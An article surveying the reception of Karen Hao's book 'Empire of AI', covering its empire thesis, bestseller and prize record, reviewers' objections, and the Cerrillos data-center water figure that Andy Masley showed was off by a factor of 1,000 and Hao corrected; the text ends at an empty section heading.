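# The reception and criticism of Karen Hao's "Empire of AI"

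## What the book argues, how it sold and what it won

*Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI* is a nonfiction book about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the people and places that supply the AI industry. Penguin Press published it in the United States on 20 May 2025. Its author, Karen Hao, trained as a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and has reported on artificial intelligence since 2018, as senior AI editor of MIT Technology Review and then at the Wall Street Journal. She began covering OpenAI in 2019 and published a long article about it in 2020.

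One strand of the book is a history of OpenAI, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded as a nonprofit. OpenAI's stated goal was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, would benefit humanity. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but he was back as chief executive within days. According to Big Think, an online magazine that interviewed Hao later in 2025, she attributes the episode to a split over how to reach AGI. Altman's side held that only a for-profit company could raise enough money, while the other side feared that private capital would divert AGI from its purpose. The second strand covers Kenya, Colombia, Chile and other countries, where Hao gathers much of the material for her thesis.

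### The empire argument

Hao compares the leading AI companies to empires, the only metaphor she has found that captures what they are. In a passage reprinted on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page, she describes how European colonial powers seized resources that did not belong to them and made subjugated people mine, farm and refine those resources for the empires' profit. They spread "racist, dehumanizing ideas of their own superiority and modernity", which justified the conquest and even won over some of the conquered. They also pointed to rival empires as a reason to hold nothing back: "In an arms race, all bets are off." Hao argues that leading AI companies now do much the same, taking data, labor, land and water from others and justifying the taking with a mission.

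The models behind ChatGPT learn from enormous collections of text. Penguin Random House's summary of *Empire of AI* lists the volume of data, along with computer chips, cheap labor, energy and water, among the things the industry's idea of success requires. Hao's less familiar example concerns small languages. Only a few languages, she writes, have enough speakers and enough writing online to train the models well. As the models become basic to the internet, she argues, speakers of other languages can use less of it, have access to fewer of the jobs it offers, and have more reason to put English or another dominant language first. Hao compares this to colonizers forcing people to abandon their own language or risk a beating. The parallel is looser here than elsewhere in her argument, because speakers of small languages lose out when the models learn too little from them, which can happen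 without the companies taking anything.

The comparison is more direct for labor. In data annotation, people, often low-paid contractors, label and sort text and images to train or filter AI systems. In Kenya, Hao interviewed contract workers who had graded graphic material by severity for the development of ChatGPT. Such workers play roughly the same role as the refiners in her colonial passage, turning raw material into something the company can use while others profit. In its summary, the publisher refers to "sweatshop wages" across the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

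The book's argument about land and water concerns data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run their models. Data centers need large sites and a lot of electricity, and many use water for cooling. Hao's main example is Chile, where she follows activists who opposed a data center that Google proposed for Cerrillos, a municipality in greater Santiago. She later corrected a figure for how much water it would use.

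Hao's argument that the AI industry resembles an empire depends on its sense of mission. She told Big Think that a "civilizing mission" is a banner under which an empire can do harm around the world, and that OpenAI persuades its employees that the end justifies the means. In her argument, the promise of AGI serves as that mission. Hao at first thought that OpenAI began with good intentions and went wrong later, but her view hardened as she worked. She now thinks the wish to dominate was there from the start, because Musk and Altman disliked Google's lead in AI, wanted it for themselves, and found a morally attractive reason to pursue it.

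Hao divides much of the AI world into "boomers", who expect AI to bring abundance, and "doomers", who expect it to kill everyone. At first she thought both stories were rhetoric that served the companies. Then, while reporting, she met people whose voices shook as they talked about AI killing their families, and she concluded that many of them meant it. She still objects to the effect of both stories, which she says present AI as inevitable and all-powerful, and so as something that a very small group ought to control. For the same reason, she dismisses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky that warns of human extinction, as a distraction from AI's harm to the environment, public health and household budgets. This dismissal assumes not only that companies misuse the fear of extinction, but that the fear is unfounded, or at least much less urgent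 than present harms. People who take the risk seriously will not accept that assumption.

Since publication, Hao has extended the empire metaphor to the American state. She told Big Think that Donald Trump's return to office made it more apt because his government was helping the industry expand instead of holding it to account. She compares this to the British East India Company, a private trading company whose power the Crown first strengthened and then absorbed, making India a British colony. In *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review in The Nation, Deck (2025) also treats the comparison with a colonial power as the book's central claim, and most of the later argument about the book has been about this claim.

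### Sources, and OpenAI's refusal to take part

Hao drew on about 300 interviews, with more than 260 people by Big Think's count. She also used emails, documents and messages from Slack, the chat program OpenAI's staff used at work. The Capital Spectator's *Book Bits* (2025), quoting an interview in Canada's Globe and Mail, credits this material for the book's close view of life inside the company. The blog post *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*, from I'd Rather Be Writing, points out that none of the more than 90 people Hao had spoken to could tell her for certain what Altman believes. He seemed to agree with opposite views depending on whom he was talking to.

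Outsiders can't easily check most of this evidence, such as private messages and confidential conversations. They have to take it largely on the reporter's word, as in most reporting on secretive companies. Published figures are easier to check, and readers later found an error in a figure for water.

OpenAI declined to cooperate with the book, though it had let Hao visit its offices for her 2020 article. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* describes her as one of the few journalists ever to get inside. A rival book, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, came out on the same day, and Hagey did have access to Altman and to his family and friends. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* reviewed the two together and called Hagey's "the authorised version", but added that it was no hagiography.

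Shortly before publication, Altman posted on social media about the coming books. In the Big Think interview, Hao said he told readers that several were on the way and that they should read the two he had taken part in. He did not name hers, but there were only three, she said, so he was in effect telling people not to read it. She said the post backfired because it drew a good deal of attention to the book.

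OpenAI had commented at some length on the 2020 article, but Hao said it had not responded to the book at all. She believed the company was trying to cover the book up with a steady run of press releases and good news. This is a weak guess at motive, since a company growing as fast as OpenAI would have been making announcements anyway.

### Bestseller lists and editions

*Empire of AI* entered the New York Times hardcover nonfiction list on 15 June 2025 at No. 15, the last place. LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) gives the rank and dates the sales to the week ending 31 May. The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), an archive of the same rankings, marks the book as new, with one week on the list. Each list reflects sales from about two weeks before its date, so the 8 June list covers the book's week of publication. The book does not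 appear on that list, a copy of which the City of Lubbock in Texas posted for its library users.

The book had dropped off the list by the following week. The list of 22 June, as reproduced by LibraryAware, had nine titles that were not on the list of 15 June, with the investor Ray Dalio's *How Countries Go Broke* at the top. In its first three weeks on sale, *Empire of AI* therefore spent one week on the hardcover list, in last place. On the book's page on her website, Hao calls it "an instant NYT bestseller". "Bestseller" is accurate, but "instant" is generous for a book that entered the list in its second week. A book's rank also depends on what else is selling that week, and early June was crowded, so the lists are weak evidence of how many copies it sold and no evidence of its sales over the following year.

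The book seems to have kept selling. The British paperback claims to be a "Sunday Times Bestseller" as well as a New York Times one, according to Cobham Books' *Empire of AI* listing. In the spring of 2026, translations into French, Japanese, Polish, Turkish, Vietnamese and several other languages were on the way, and Hao had a speaking tour that included Turin, Warsaw, Lusaka, Auckland and São Paulo.

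Penguin published the British paperback on 30 April 2026 at £12.99, with a different subtitle, *Inside the reckless race for total domination*. The American paperback, which has a list price of $20, followed on 19 May 2026, according to the German bookseller Osiander, almost exactly a year after the hardcover.

### Prizes and lists

The book received its first honors in 2025, though it won neither prize. The Financial Times and the asset manager Schroders longlisted it for their Business Book of the Year. It evidently got no further, since publicity for the 2026 paperback still mentions only the longlist. The British bookshop chain Foyles shortlisted it for its nonfiction book of the year.

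Time magazine then named Hao to TIME100 AI, its annual list of the hundred people it considers most influential in the field. The magazine based its choice on the book, which it called "a bestselling page-turner". Time also wrote that Hao was "fundamentally shaping many people's perceptions" of OpenAI, the line her publisher quotes most often.

Penguin Random House says that Smithsonian, Scientific American and Elle named the book one of the best of the year, and that the New York Times named it a "Notable Book". Hao's website adds the Financial Times, The Economist and the New York Times to the publications that named it a best book of the year. The publisher describes the Times selection more exactly, because the Times keeps its list of about a hundred notable books separate from its much shorter list of the year's best.

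The larger prizes followed in the spring of 2026, after Hao had corrected the water figure. On 26 March the National Book Critics Circle (2026) gave *Empire of AI* its nonfiction award at a ceremony in New York. The Circle has more than 850 members, all critics and editors, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *US book critics honor Nobel laureate and South Korean novelist Han Kang* (2026). Christoph Irmscher, who chaired the nonfiction committee, called the book "a gripping tale in which there are no heroes, not even tragic ones". He also said it showed convincingly how altruistic ideas had become "a naked quest for dominance, reliant on networks of exploitative labor". He thus endorsed two parts of the empire argument, labor and the mission. He did not mention water or land in the remarks the Circle published.

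In April Hao received a Whiting Award, which the Whiting Foundation gives to a writer rather than a book. The distinction matters little in her case, since *Empire of AI* is her only book and the foundation's page prints two extracts from it. The judges praised "the literary art of investigative journalism" and her "precise storytelling". They also adopted her thesis in language as strong as anything in the extracts, saying that her writing reveals the "hubris and moral bankruptcy" of people who want to change the fabric of human existence.

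*Empire of AI* won the Los Angeles Times Book Prize on 17 April. The Book Place's listing gives the category as science and technology. Of the book's awards, this one is most clearly for writing about a technical subject, while the others are for journalism, business writing or literature.

Hao lists the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein Book Award for Excellence in Journalism among the awards she has won, and so does the publisher's description of *Empire of AI* on the library lending app Libby. Both have an interest in promoting the book, but the publisher is unlikely to have invented a win that the library could quickly deny. The $15,000 award goes to working journalists whose books bring attention to matters of national or global importance. Texas State Library's *2026 NYPL's Helen Bernstein Book Award for Excellence in Journalism Finalists* (2026) reports that an 11-person committee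 at the New York library read more than 100 books to choose the finalists, and that the winner would be announced in May. The publisher's description also lists a Nautilus Book Award and the Porchlight Business Book Award, which comes from an American bookseller that specializes in business titles.

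## What reviewers praised and what they disputed

Reviewers mostly shared the prize judges' high opinion of Hao's reporting, but they disagreed about what it proves. Socialist reviewers accepted almost all of the empire argument. Several reviewers who expect AI to become much more powerful thought she had avoided the most important question about it.

### The reporting

In the New York Times, Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor and former White House official, called the book "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley", a line Hendrix (2025) quoted in *Decolonizing the Future*, a podcast interview with Hao. Deck, who counted reporting from half a dozen countries, likewise thought her claims strongest where they rest on particular places and people. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* called the book a "jaw-dropping indictment" and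 praised Hao's clarity and objectivity. Praise for objectivity is surprising given the book's strong thesis, and some admirers valued nearly the opposite quality. Khurana's *The New Colonialism*, a review for the Washington chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, welcomed the book as a call to action.

Hao's website quotes praise from other reviews, including one by Benjamin Wallace-Wells of The New Yorker, who found the reporting inside OpenAI exceptional. He was also persuaded that the public should think less about whether AI is sentient and more about labor and the environment. Mat Honan of MIT Technology Review, where Hao used to be an editor, admired her "big ideas" as well as her reporting. Such selections leave out reservations. The site quotes The Economist's "Deeply researched, gripping", but the full review applied those words to both Hao's book and Keach Hagey's *The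 Optimist*, and later objected to the comparison with empires.

Tibor Dessewffy, in *Too early to tell*, a long review for the Center for Digital Action, found the history of OpenAI the most persuasive part of the book. Hao describes a series of steps rather than a single moment of betrayal. OpenAI took Microsoft's money, created a company with a cap on investors' profits and turned its research into products, and each step made some sense to the people who took it. Dessewffy found her main figures neither heroes nor villains. Tom Johnson, the technical writer behind I'd Rather Be Writing, by contrast, called her portrait of Altman harsh and unforgiving. He suspected that the empire argument needed a supervillain, though he granted that she had a compelling body of facts behind it. He remembered a milder Altman in *Supremacy*, Parmy Olson's earlier book on the AI race. Olson has endorsed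 Hao's book as "an epic exposé".

### The comparison with "The Optimist"

Hao's and Hagey's books came out on the same day and both covered Altman and the same boardroom crisis, so reviewers had reason to compare them. Altman had cooperated with only one of the two writers, which made the comparison more useful because reviewers could see whether access to him had changed the story.

*Book Review*, which appeared in the AI policy newsletter Transformer the day before publication, covered Hao's book alongside Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and judged that the two succeeded "to varying degrees". It found that Hao confirmed virtually everything in Hagey's account and often added to it. According to both books, Sam Altman misled colleagues and board members so often that the board could not supervise him. Hagey reports that the push to remove him began with two senior executives, Mira Murati and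 Ilya Sutskever, rather than with the board's independent members. She also traces the complaints back to Loopt, Altman's first company, where colleagues twice asked the board to dismiss him.

The agreement between Hao and Hagey matters because much of Hao's evidence is private. They probably spoke to some of the same people, so their accounts are not fully independent. Still, Hagey had every chance to hear Altman's side, and she formed a similar picture of his conduct. The Economist concluded from the two books that Hao's concerns about Altman seemed valid.

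Hagey and Hao differ more in how they judge Altman. According to The Economist, Hagey attributes some of his behavior to a dislike of conflict and Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast, and appears to think the end justifies the means. Hao accuses OpenAI of betraying its mission, and the magazine thought her lack of access gave her account "more bite". Transformer's reviewer saw the same difference in how the two covered the scandal over OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements, finding that Hagey was sometimes too quick to let Altman have the last word, while Hao showed him lying.

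Transformer's reviewer nevertheless preferred *The Optimist*, which is more than a hundred pages shorter, and found it better at connecting Altman's early career with what came later. Johnson also found Hao's book endless at times. *AI's Hot, Hot Mess*, an essay on the writer Paul Ford's website Ftrain, criticized parts of the first third for seeming to address people on the internet more than general readers. Deck found the empire argument convincing but noticed that it often fell into the background while Hao returned to office intrigue in San Francisco.

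### Is "empire" the right word?

Deck begins his case for the empire argument with scaling laws, which OpenAI did much to popularize. Researchers use these laws to predict how much a model will improve as they increase its training data, the computation used to train it, and its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it). A company that relies on them always has a reason to seek more resources of every kind, including land and water for data centers. Deck compares this constant pursuit of more to the expansionism of European empires. He also points out that OpenAI was not the first technology company to behave this way, and that Hao spends little time on Google, Meta and the others that pursued global growth before it. The idea is also not new, as scholars have written about "data colonialism" since 2019.

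Reviewers who accept the empire argument interpret it differently. Newfield (2025), in *How Do We Escape Today's AI?*, takes "empire" literally, based on the British subtitle's "race for total domination". The South African Daily Maverick (2025) describes an empire built on computing power, data and labor instead of land or oil, although Hao says the companies take land too. Judith Bishop, in *AI will kill us/save us* for Australian Book Review, extends the idea to her own country. An Australian government advisory body had recommended considering weaker protection for personal data and copyrighted work, and she saw little difference in kind between that proposal and the acts of colonial submission in the book. Her use of "empire" is far removed from conquest, since it covers a rich democracy's choice about its own copyright law.

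Speak Out Socialists' *Book Review* admires the book and sees in it rich men doing what all capitalists must do to stay in business. This reading unintentionally raises a difficulty, because if ordinary competition explains OpenAI's conduct, it is not clear what "empire" adds. Dessewffy makes this an explicit objection, asking whether Hao has found a new form of empire or only given the familiar workings of digital capitalism a more dramatic name. He argues that the AI industry exploits and sometimes worsens inequality that already existed, whereas colonial powers created much of the inequality they profited from.

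Johnson names the most concrete differences: AI companies do not enforce their control with armies, and they must obey the laws of the countries where they work. He and Dessewffy both observe that Hao draws only one specific historical parallel, with the British East India Company. The parallel is awkward because the East India Company, unlike AI companies, had a large army.

Some of Hao's material supports Johnson. In Uruguay, she interviewed Daniel Pena, a scholar who sued to make the environment ministry disclose how much water a planned Google data center would use, and won in 2023. In Chile, residents' opposition helped stop the project in Cerrillos. Hao told Big Think that dozens of communities were protesting against data centers and in effect blocking or reshaping them. People in colonies could rarely refuse in these ways. But a law protects people only if their government is willing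 to enforce it. Bishop points to Hao's description of a Kenyan government "hungry for foreign investment", which let companies run content moderation that harmed its citizens.

Hao compares the AI boom to the cotton gin, which made cotton growing more profitable in the American South and so, in her words, "only served to intensify slavery". Transformer's reviewer accepted that AI involves many exploitative practices but thought repeated comparisons with slavery and colonialism risked trivializing both. The Economist also thought Hao "goes too far" here, but gave no reason.

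Hao defends the term "empire" by pointing to what AI companies share with historical empires. She told Scientific American that she uses it because of the companies' enormous scale, their controlling influence, and the tactics they used to build economic and political power. Bellan (2025), in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, compares the promise of AGI to the role of Christianity in European colonialism, as a belief that justified expansion. Dessewffy and Johnson both note that, besides the mission, the resources and the labor, Hao finds control over knowledge in empires old and new, since AI companies hire many of the researchers who might otherwise study AI independently. *Missing from the Future*, a left-wing newsletter essay by jodi7768, cites Hao's figure that by 2020 industry produced 91 percent of the best-performing models.

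If Hao claims only that AI companies share these four features with empires, their lack of an army does not refute her. But that claim justifies less condemnation, because a company can share all four with the East India Company and still be much less bad. Much of the force of the word "empire" comes from violence, which the comparison leaves out.

### The data workers

Even hostile reviewers admired the chapters on data annotation. In Kenya, Hao met Mophat Okinyi, whose employer, Sama, had a contract to help build OpenAI's content filters. Okinyi had to review 15,000 pieces of sexual text a month, some of it describing child abuse, for less than $13 a day, as Deck recounts. He became depressed, and his wife left him. Transformer's reviewer thought Hao was at her best here, and Ftrain's essayist wanted ten times as much of this material.

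Bishop worked for seventeen years at Appen, one of the companies that supply such labor, though in a different division from the one Hao describes. She writes that what she saw from a distance supports Hao's account. Platforms managed workers by algorithm and treated them as disposable, and data companies moved from country to country in search of people who would accept the terms. Bishop sympathizes with the book, but her account of the business model is still some of the best outside evidence that Hao's cases are not isolated.

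The life stories seemed somewhat cherry-picked to Johnson, who could not tell how well they represented the wider workforce. Bishop's testimony partly addresses this concern by describing how the companies work, but it provides little evidence of how many workers suffer as Okinyi did.

Dessewffy questions how Hao assigns blame. For a Venezuelan living through hyperinflation, online data work may be a way to survive, and he does not think exploitation fully describes it. The work leaves people vulnerable but gives them limited control over their lives. Hao's reporting is compatible with this view. Ftrain's essay quotes her account of Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who found work through Appen and did not dislike the work itself. Fuentes wanted a full-time contract, a manager she could talk to, a steady salary and health care. A company can provide vital income in a ruined economy and still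 be at fault for the terms it offers, and Hao can criticize those terms without showing that AI companies caused Venezuela's collapse.

### AGI and catastrophic risk

Many reviewers liked Hao's refusal to argue about the distant future. Jacobin's *Sam Altman’s AI Empire Relies on Brutal Labor Exploitation* (2025) called her case against dwelling on hypotheticals convincing when present AI has so many problems. Deck went further and wrote that nobody should discuss "AI safety" in terms of hypotheticals, since the harms are already here. Both Bishop and The Atlantic's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not Intelligent* discussed the book together with *The AI Con*, in which Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that hype drives much of the industry. That pairing makes Hao's book look more like a skeptic's book about the technology than it does next to *The Optimist*, where it looks like a study of Altman.

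Transformer's reviewer objected to Hao's skepticism about AGI. Hao had told Scientific American that AGI is an "inherently unmoored" concept because scientists do not agree on what intelligence is. The reviewer replied that most definitions of AGI do not require such agreement. OpenAI's own definition refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and people can discuss how such systems would affect jobs or research without first agreeing on what intelligence is. The reviewer thought Hao never seriously considered those effects and dismissed catastrophic risks as speculative, "as though risks shouldn't be addressed until they're on our doorstep". The reviewer also complained that Hao favors open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but said almost nothing about the harm people already do with them. This last complaint is telling because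 it applies Hao's own standard, present harm, to a technology she likes.

Two more sympathetic readers noticed the same gap. Dessewffy wrote that Hao treats AGI as a story that organizes a company and never assesses at length whether anyone could build it, which tends to make people who take it seriously look naive or manipulative. In his view, she left little room for optimists whose hopes came from watching the technology improve. Johnson, a technical writer for more than twenty years, was one of those optimists. He had gone from writing documentation to steering AI systems that write it, and he found it hard to see AGI mainly as a tool of manipulation. He added that Hao never explicitly denies AI's power to transform society.

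Hao's main reply, which she also makes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that talk of extinction serves the companies and distracts from other harms. She told Big Think that the people who warn of extinction set out to slow the technology down and somehow did the opposite. Her argument has some merit, since fear of dangerous AI was among the motives for founding both OpenAI and Anthropic. But if the danger is real, the mistakes of those who first warned of it are a reason to find better ways to reduce it.

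Part of the skepticism is also out of date. In the same 2025 interview, Hao said that after GPT-5 the public had become more doubtful that OpenAI was producing real advances. By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and were doing a growing share of the leading labs' research. These developments make it much harder to discuss AGI only as a story the industry tells, though they don't show that catastrophe is likely and have no bearing on how companies treat Kenyan workers.

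### Users, benefits and alternatives

Ftrain's essay was favorable to the book but found "one big thing" missing, the users. Hundreds of millions of people had adopted AI products and their careers were changing, but they appear only in the background of Hao's book. The essay argued that there was more to the industry than harm. By late 2026 more than a billion people used AI, so the omission has grown. The essay also complained that AI coding tools failed to finish tasks or wiped out databases. This was common in 2025, but by late 2026 coding agents often completed work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

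Hao draws on *Power and Progress*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, to argue that technological revolutions promise progress but tend to reverse it for people without power. Transformer's reviewer replied that over time technology has improved life expectancy, child mortality and living standards across all of society. Both can be true, since a new machine may ruin one generation of workers and enrich their great-grandchildren. Hao is writing about people who are working now, so she has good reason to start with the generation that is harmed, but her case would have been stronger if she had said what she thought of the long-run gains. Acemoglu endorsed the book, which suggests he did not mind how she used his work.

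Near the end, Hao says she does not mean to dismiss AI in its entirety, which surprised Johnson after so many pages that suggested otherwise. He thought that once she had the empire argument, she began arranging details to strengthen it. A member of his book club replied that a one-sided book was a welcome balance to the many that promote AI uncritically. This is a fair defense of the book as one among many, but it does not help someone who reads only this one.

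Hao's final chapter describes the AI she would prefer, with smaller models built for particular tasks, fair pay for data workers and communities that consent to the use of their data. Her main example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organization in New Zealand that built speech recognition for its own language. Bishop found it a genuine alternative. Others liked the aim but doubted the plan, which Science News called "a little rudimentary". Johnson pointed out that OpenAI also began with altruistic aims and compromised them when it needed money for computing, and Hao does not explain why small projects would be more likely to keep theirs if they had to compete. *Missing from the Future* compares her plan to early promises about the web, which was also supposed to spread power but ended up concentrating it.

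Hao wants regulators and institutions to redistribute knowledge, resources and influence. Dessewffy objected that if the companies are as powerful as she says, they are well placed to prevent this, and that most users, who see AI as a convenience, may not care enough to insist on it. He concluded that her proposals work better as a moral compass than as a program. Hao has since conceded part of the point, telling Big Think that new regulation was unlikely in the current political climate. She now puts more hope in lawsuits and local protests.

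Dessewffy complains more broadly that Hao writes as though the outcome were settled, when earlier digital technologies fulfilled neither the worst fears about them nor the grandest promises. This complaint is less convincing. It applies more to Hao's tone than to her conclusions, since he also says the book's greatest strength is to show that AI's future depends on political choices.

Few of these objections concern facts. None of the critics disputes a particular event in Hao's history of OpenAI, although better data could settle how typical the workers' stories she tells are. The complaints that the book leaves out users, says nothing about open-weight models and has a thin final chapter are about emphasis. The objection to comparing AI companies with slaveholders is about values. So, in part, is the disagreement over how much weight a writer should give to present suffering against a possible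 catastrophe, though that also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Reviewers paid less attention to the book's numbers. Dessewffy took its comparisons of energy use as a way to convey scale, without technical precision. Bishop repeated the figure for water in Cerrillos without questioning it, but the writer Andy Masley did question it.

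## How the Cerrillos water comparison went wrong and was corrected

In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) objected to several passages on water, especially a comparison in the book's chapter on the environment. Google applied in 2019 to build a data center in Cerrillos, which has about 88,000 residents. MOSACAT, a local group that campaigns on water issues, read the 347-page filing and found that the center would use an estimated 169 liters of water a second to cool its servers. Based on this rate, Hao wrote that in a year the center "could use more than one thousand times" as much water as everyone living in Cerrillos. She made the same claim in an interview with Tech Policy Press.

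Masley, who is not a water specialist, headed an effective altruism group in Washington, D.C., at the time. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for ways to do the most good. He told WIRED that he was "just some guy" who had become interested in how the media covered AI and water, partly because people at parties reproached him for using ChatGPT. He denies that the AI industry pays him. Anyone can repeat his calculations about the Cerrillos figure, so his argument doesn't depend on his credentials.

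### The sum and the missing factor of 1,000

Hao set out her working in an endnote. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so 169 liters a second comes to 5,329,584,000 liters a year. She gave the water use of Cerrillos in 2019 as 5,097,946 liters, and divided:

5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946 ≈ 1,045

The division is right, but the second number was in cubic meters. A cubic meter is 1,000 liters, so the people of Cerrillos had used about 5.1 billion liters, and the correct ratio is 1.045. If it had run at its full rate all year, the data center would have used about 4.5 percent more water than the residents did at home.

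Dividing the printed figure by the population shows the mistake. For 88,000 people, 5,097,946 liters a year is about 0.16 liters each per day, roughly a small glass for all uses. An adult needs two to four liters a day just to drink. With the correct unit, the figure is about 159 liters per person per day, close to the Chilean urban average of 170 to 180 that Masley cites. He points out that even during Cape Town's 2018 water emergency, the daily limit was 50 liters per person.

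A reader commenting on Masley's post noticed another sign of the error in the same chapter. Hao wrote that Google's planned data center in Uruguay would use two million gallons a day, as much as 55,000 people. The rate for Cerrillos works out to about 3.9 million gallons a day, roughly double, but the book's comparison implied that this equaled the water use of 88 million people.

Masley did not have Hao's source when he wrote the post, but he found a public document on water demand in the area supplied by SMAPA, the municipal water service for Maipú, Cerrillos and part of Estación Central. SMAPA serves about 650,000 people. The document listed consumption in 2019 as 54,148,639 cubic meters, or about 230 liters per person per day, which probably includes use by businesses. Cerrillos accounted for about a tenth of demand, or about 5.4 million cubic meters. Hao's figure for households was 5.1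 million, in an unknown unit. Because the two numbers were so close, Masley concluded, correctly, that hers was also in cubic meters.

### How it passed checking

Hao replied in the comments under the post, where her exchange with Masley shows that she had suspected this error before publication. Her figure came from a freedom-of-information request to SMAPA, which asked how many liters households in Cerrillos and Maipú had consumed in 2018 and 2019. SMAPA replied with a short table that listed 5,097,946.72 for Cerrillos in 2019. The numbers "initially seemed strange" to Hao, so she had her collaborator, a Chilean journalist, ask SMAPA whether it had supplied cubic meters instead of liters. SMAPA never answered. Hao and her collaborator then spoke to Chilean journalists and organizations that had followed the Google project, who corroborated the numbers, and she printed the figure unchanged.

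Hao had asked the agency the right question, so she was not careless in the ordinary sense. But when it didn't reply, she relied on other people's agreement instead of working out what the number would mean for one resident. In the acknowledgments she thanks four fact-checkers, who compared details in the draft with documents and sources. That kind of checking could easily miss this mistake, because the digits in the book matched those in the document.

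Local agreement may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed. *Los costos de estar conectados*, by the law student and environmental activist Vallejos Calderón, ran in a University of Chile magazine and appears to date from 2022. It said that the Google center at maximum capacity would use in 24 hours what the homes of Cerrillos use in a year. At 169 liters a second, the center would use 14.6 million liters a day. That is nearly three times 5.1 million liters but only about 0.3 percent of 5.1 billion, so the claim makes sense only with the wrong unit. The same mistake seems to have circulated in Chile for years before Hao's book came out. If the people she consulted had taken the figure from each other, or from the same SMAPA table, their agreement was not an independent check.

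Hao and Masley still describe the cause of the error differently. In her later correction, Hao (2025) says the government document gave its figures as "litros de agua", liters of water, when they were cubic meters. Masley, to whom she had emailed the document, replied that the table had no units and called its figures only "amounts". His description is more exact, because in the text Hao copied into her comment, the word "liters" appears in the applicant's question, which SMAPA repeated above its answer. But SMAPA shares the blame, since it answered a question about liters with numbers that had no units, and readers could easily take them as liters. Masley's first guess, that Hao had confused the units herself, was wrong.

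### The correction

On 17 November 2025, six months after the book came out, Masley added a note to his post about Hao's reply. She had put most of his criticisms down to "philosophical differences" and did not yet concede the error, but she promised that her collaborator would ask SMAPA again, in person if necessary. In a thread on X before the end of the month, she acknowledged a substantial error and thanked Masley for pointing it out, WIRED reported.

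Hao published a formal correction on her website on 17 December, writing that she and her collaborator had investigated and confirmed the mistake. She accepted that a simple check of the document's numbers would have prevented it and took "full responsibility". She revised the sentence on page 288 of the hardback to say that the center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos" over a year. She also corrected a separate paragraph about AI's water use worldwide. On 18 December Masley added another note to the top of his post, praising her for being "super direct" and for fixing the two main errors he had found, though he still disagreed with parts of her presentation.

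Hao had submitted the new line to her publisher when Masley wrote that she had "updated the book", but copies already in shops and homes still had the old one. Both paperbacks came out more than four months later, which gave Penguin time to make the change. Hao's post mentions only the hardback, however, so it doesn't show whether either paperback has the new sentence.

### Why Masley said 4,500 and Hao corrected by 1,000

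The unit error accounts for a factor of 1,000, but Masley wrote that Hao's figure was about 4,500 times too high, because he also disputed the 169 liters a second. This was the most water the center would be allowed to draw. He argued that companies ask for enough to cover the worst case, with every server busy and every cooling system at full capacity on the hottest days of summer. It is also easier to get a generous limit at the start than to ask for more later. Multiplying the maximum by every second in a year therefore assumes worst-case conditions all year.

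Masley estimated the center's actual use from Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon. By his account, they had the same daily limit but used 275 million gallons in a year, about 20 percent of what the limit allowed. He concluded that the Cerrillos center would use about 0.22 times as much water as the municipality's residents. By that estimate, the book's figure of 1,000 times was roughly 4,500 times too high.

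His calculations are slightly inconsistent. He rounded the likely draw to a million gallons a day, which is closer to 26 percent of the maximum than to 20. He converted this to 3.8 million liters a day but gave the annual total as 1.77 billion liters, when it should be 1.39 billion. The error barely affects his conclusion that the center would add about 3 percent to demand on SMAPA's system, since the correct figure is 2.6 percent.

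| Assumed draw | Liters a year | Multiple of household use in Cerrillos | Share of all SMAPA consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted maximum, all year | 5.33 billion | 1.05 | 9.8% |
| Masley's million gallons a day | 1.39 billion | 0.27 | 2.6% |
| 20 percent of the maximum | 1.07 billion | 0.21 | 2.0% |

Hao refused to apply a discount, arguing that any particular figure would be speculation because the center had not been built and researchers have not agreed on how far actual use falls below the permitted maximum. She preferred to use the number Google had given the government, with the words "could use". She also argued that a limit can rise after construction. In Aragon, Spain, Amazon asked the regional government to let its three existing data centers use 48 percent more water, because climate change would bring higher temperatures and more heat waves.

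Her first reason is a good argument against printing Masley's estimate as fact. He drew it from one site in another climate, and his claim that no data center regularly uses its full allowance is much broader than his evidence. Amazon's request in Aragon also counts somewhat against him, because a company that expected to use only a fifth of its allowance would have little reason to ask for half as much again. But Amazon may have needed the extra water for a few very hot weeks, which would tell us little about its use over a whole year. In a proposal for another part of Santiago, Microsoft expected to use evaporative cooling on only about 25 days a year, according to Vallejos Calderón. That system works differently from Google's cooling towers, so the figure doesn't apply to Cerrillos, but it is an example of how far peak use can exceed the average.

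Water use across Google's data centers supports Masley better than The Dalles alone does. The largest user, a data center in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, and most of the others used far less, according to WIRED. At its permitted maximum, the Cerrillos center would have used over 40 percent more than the one in Iowa.

Hao's corrected sentence is true of the permitted limit, but only barely. The center would have used more water than the residents only if it had averaged at least 96 percent of its permitted maximum over the year. Readers can't tell from "could use" how remote that possibility is. Hao could have avoided the problem by writing that 169 liters a second was the maximum, without estimating how much less the center would actually use.

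### Wells, not taps

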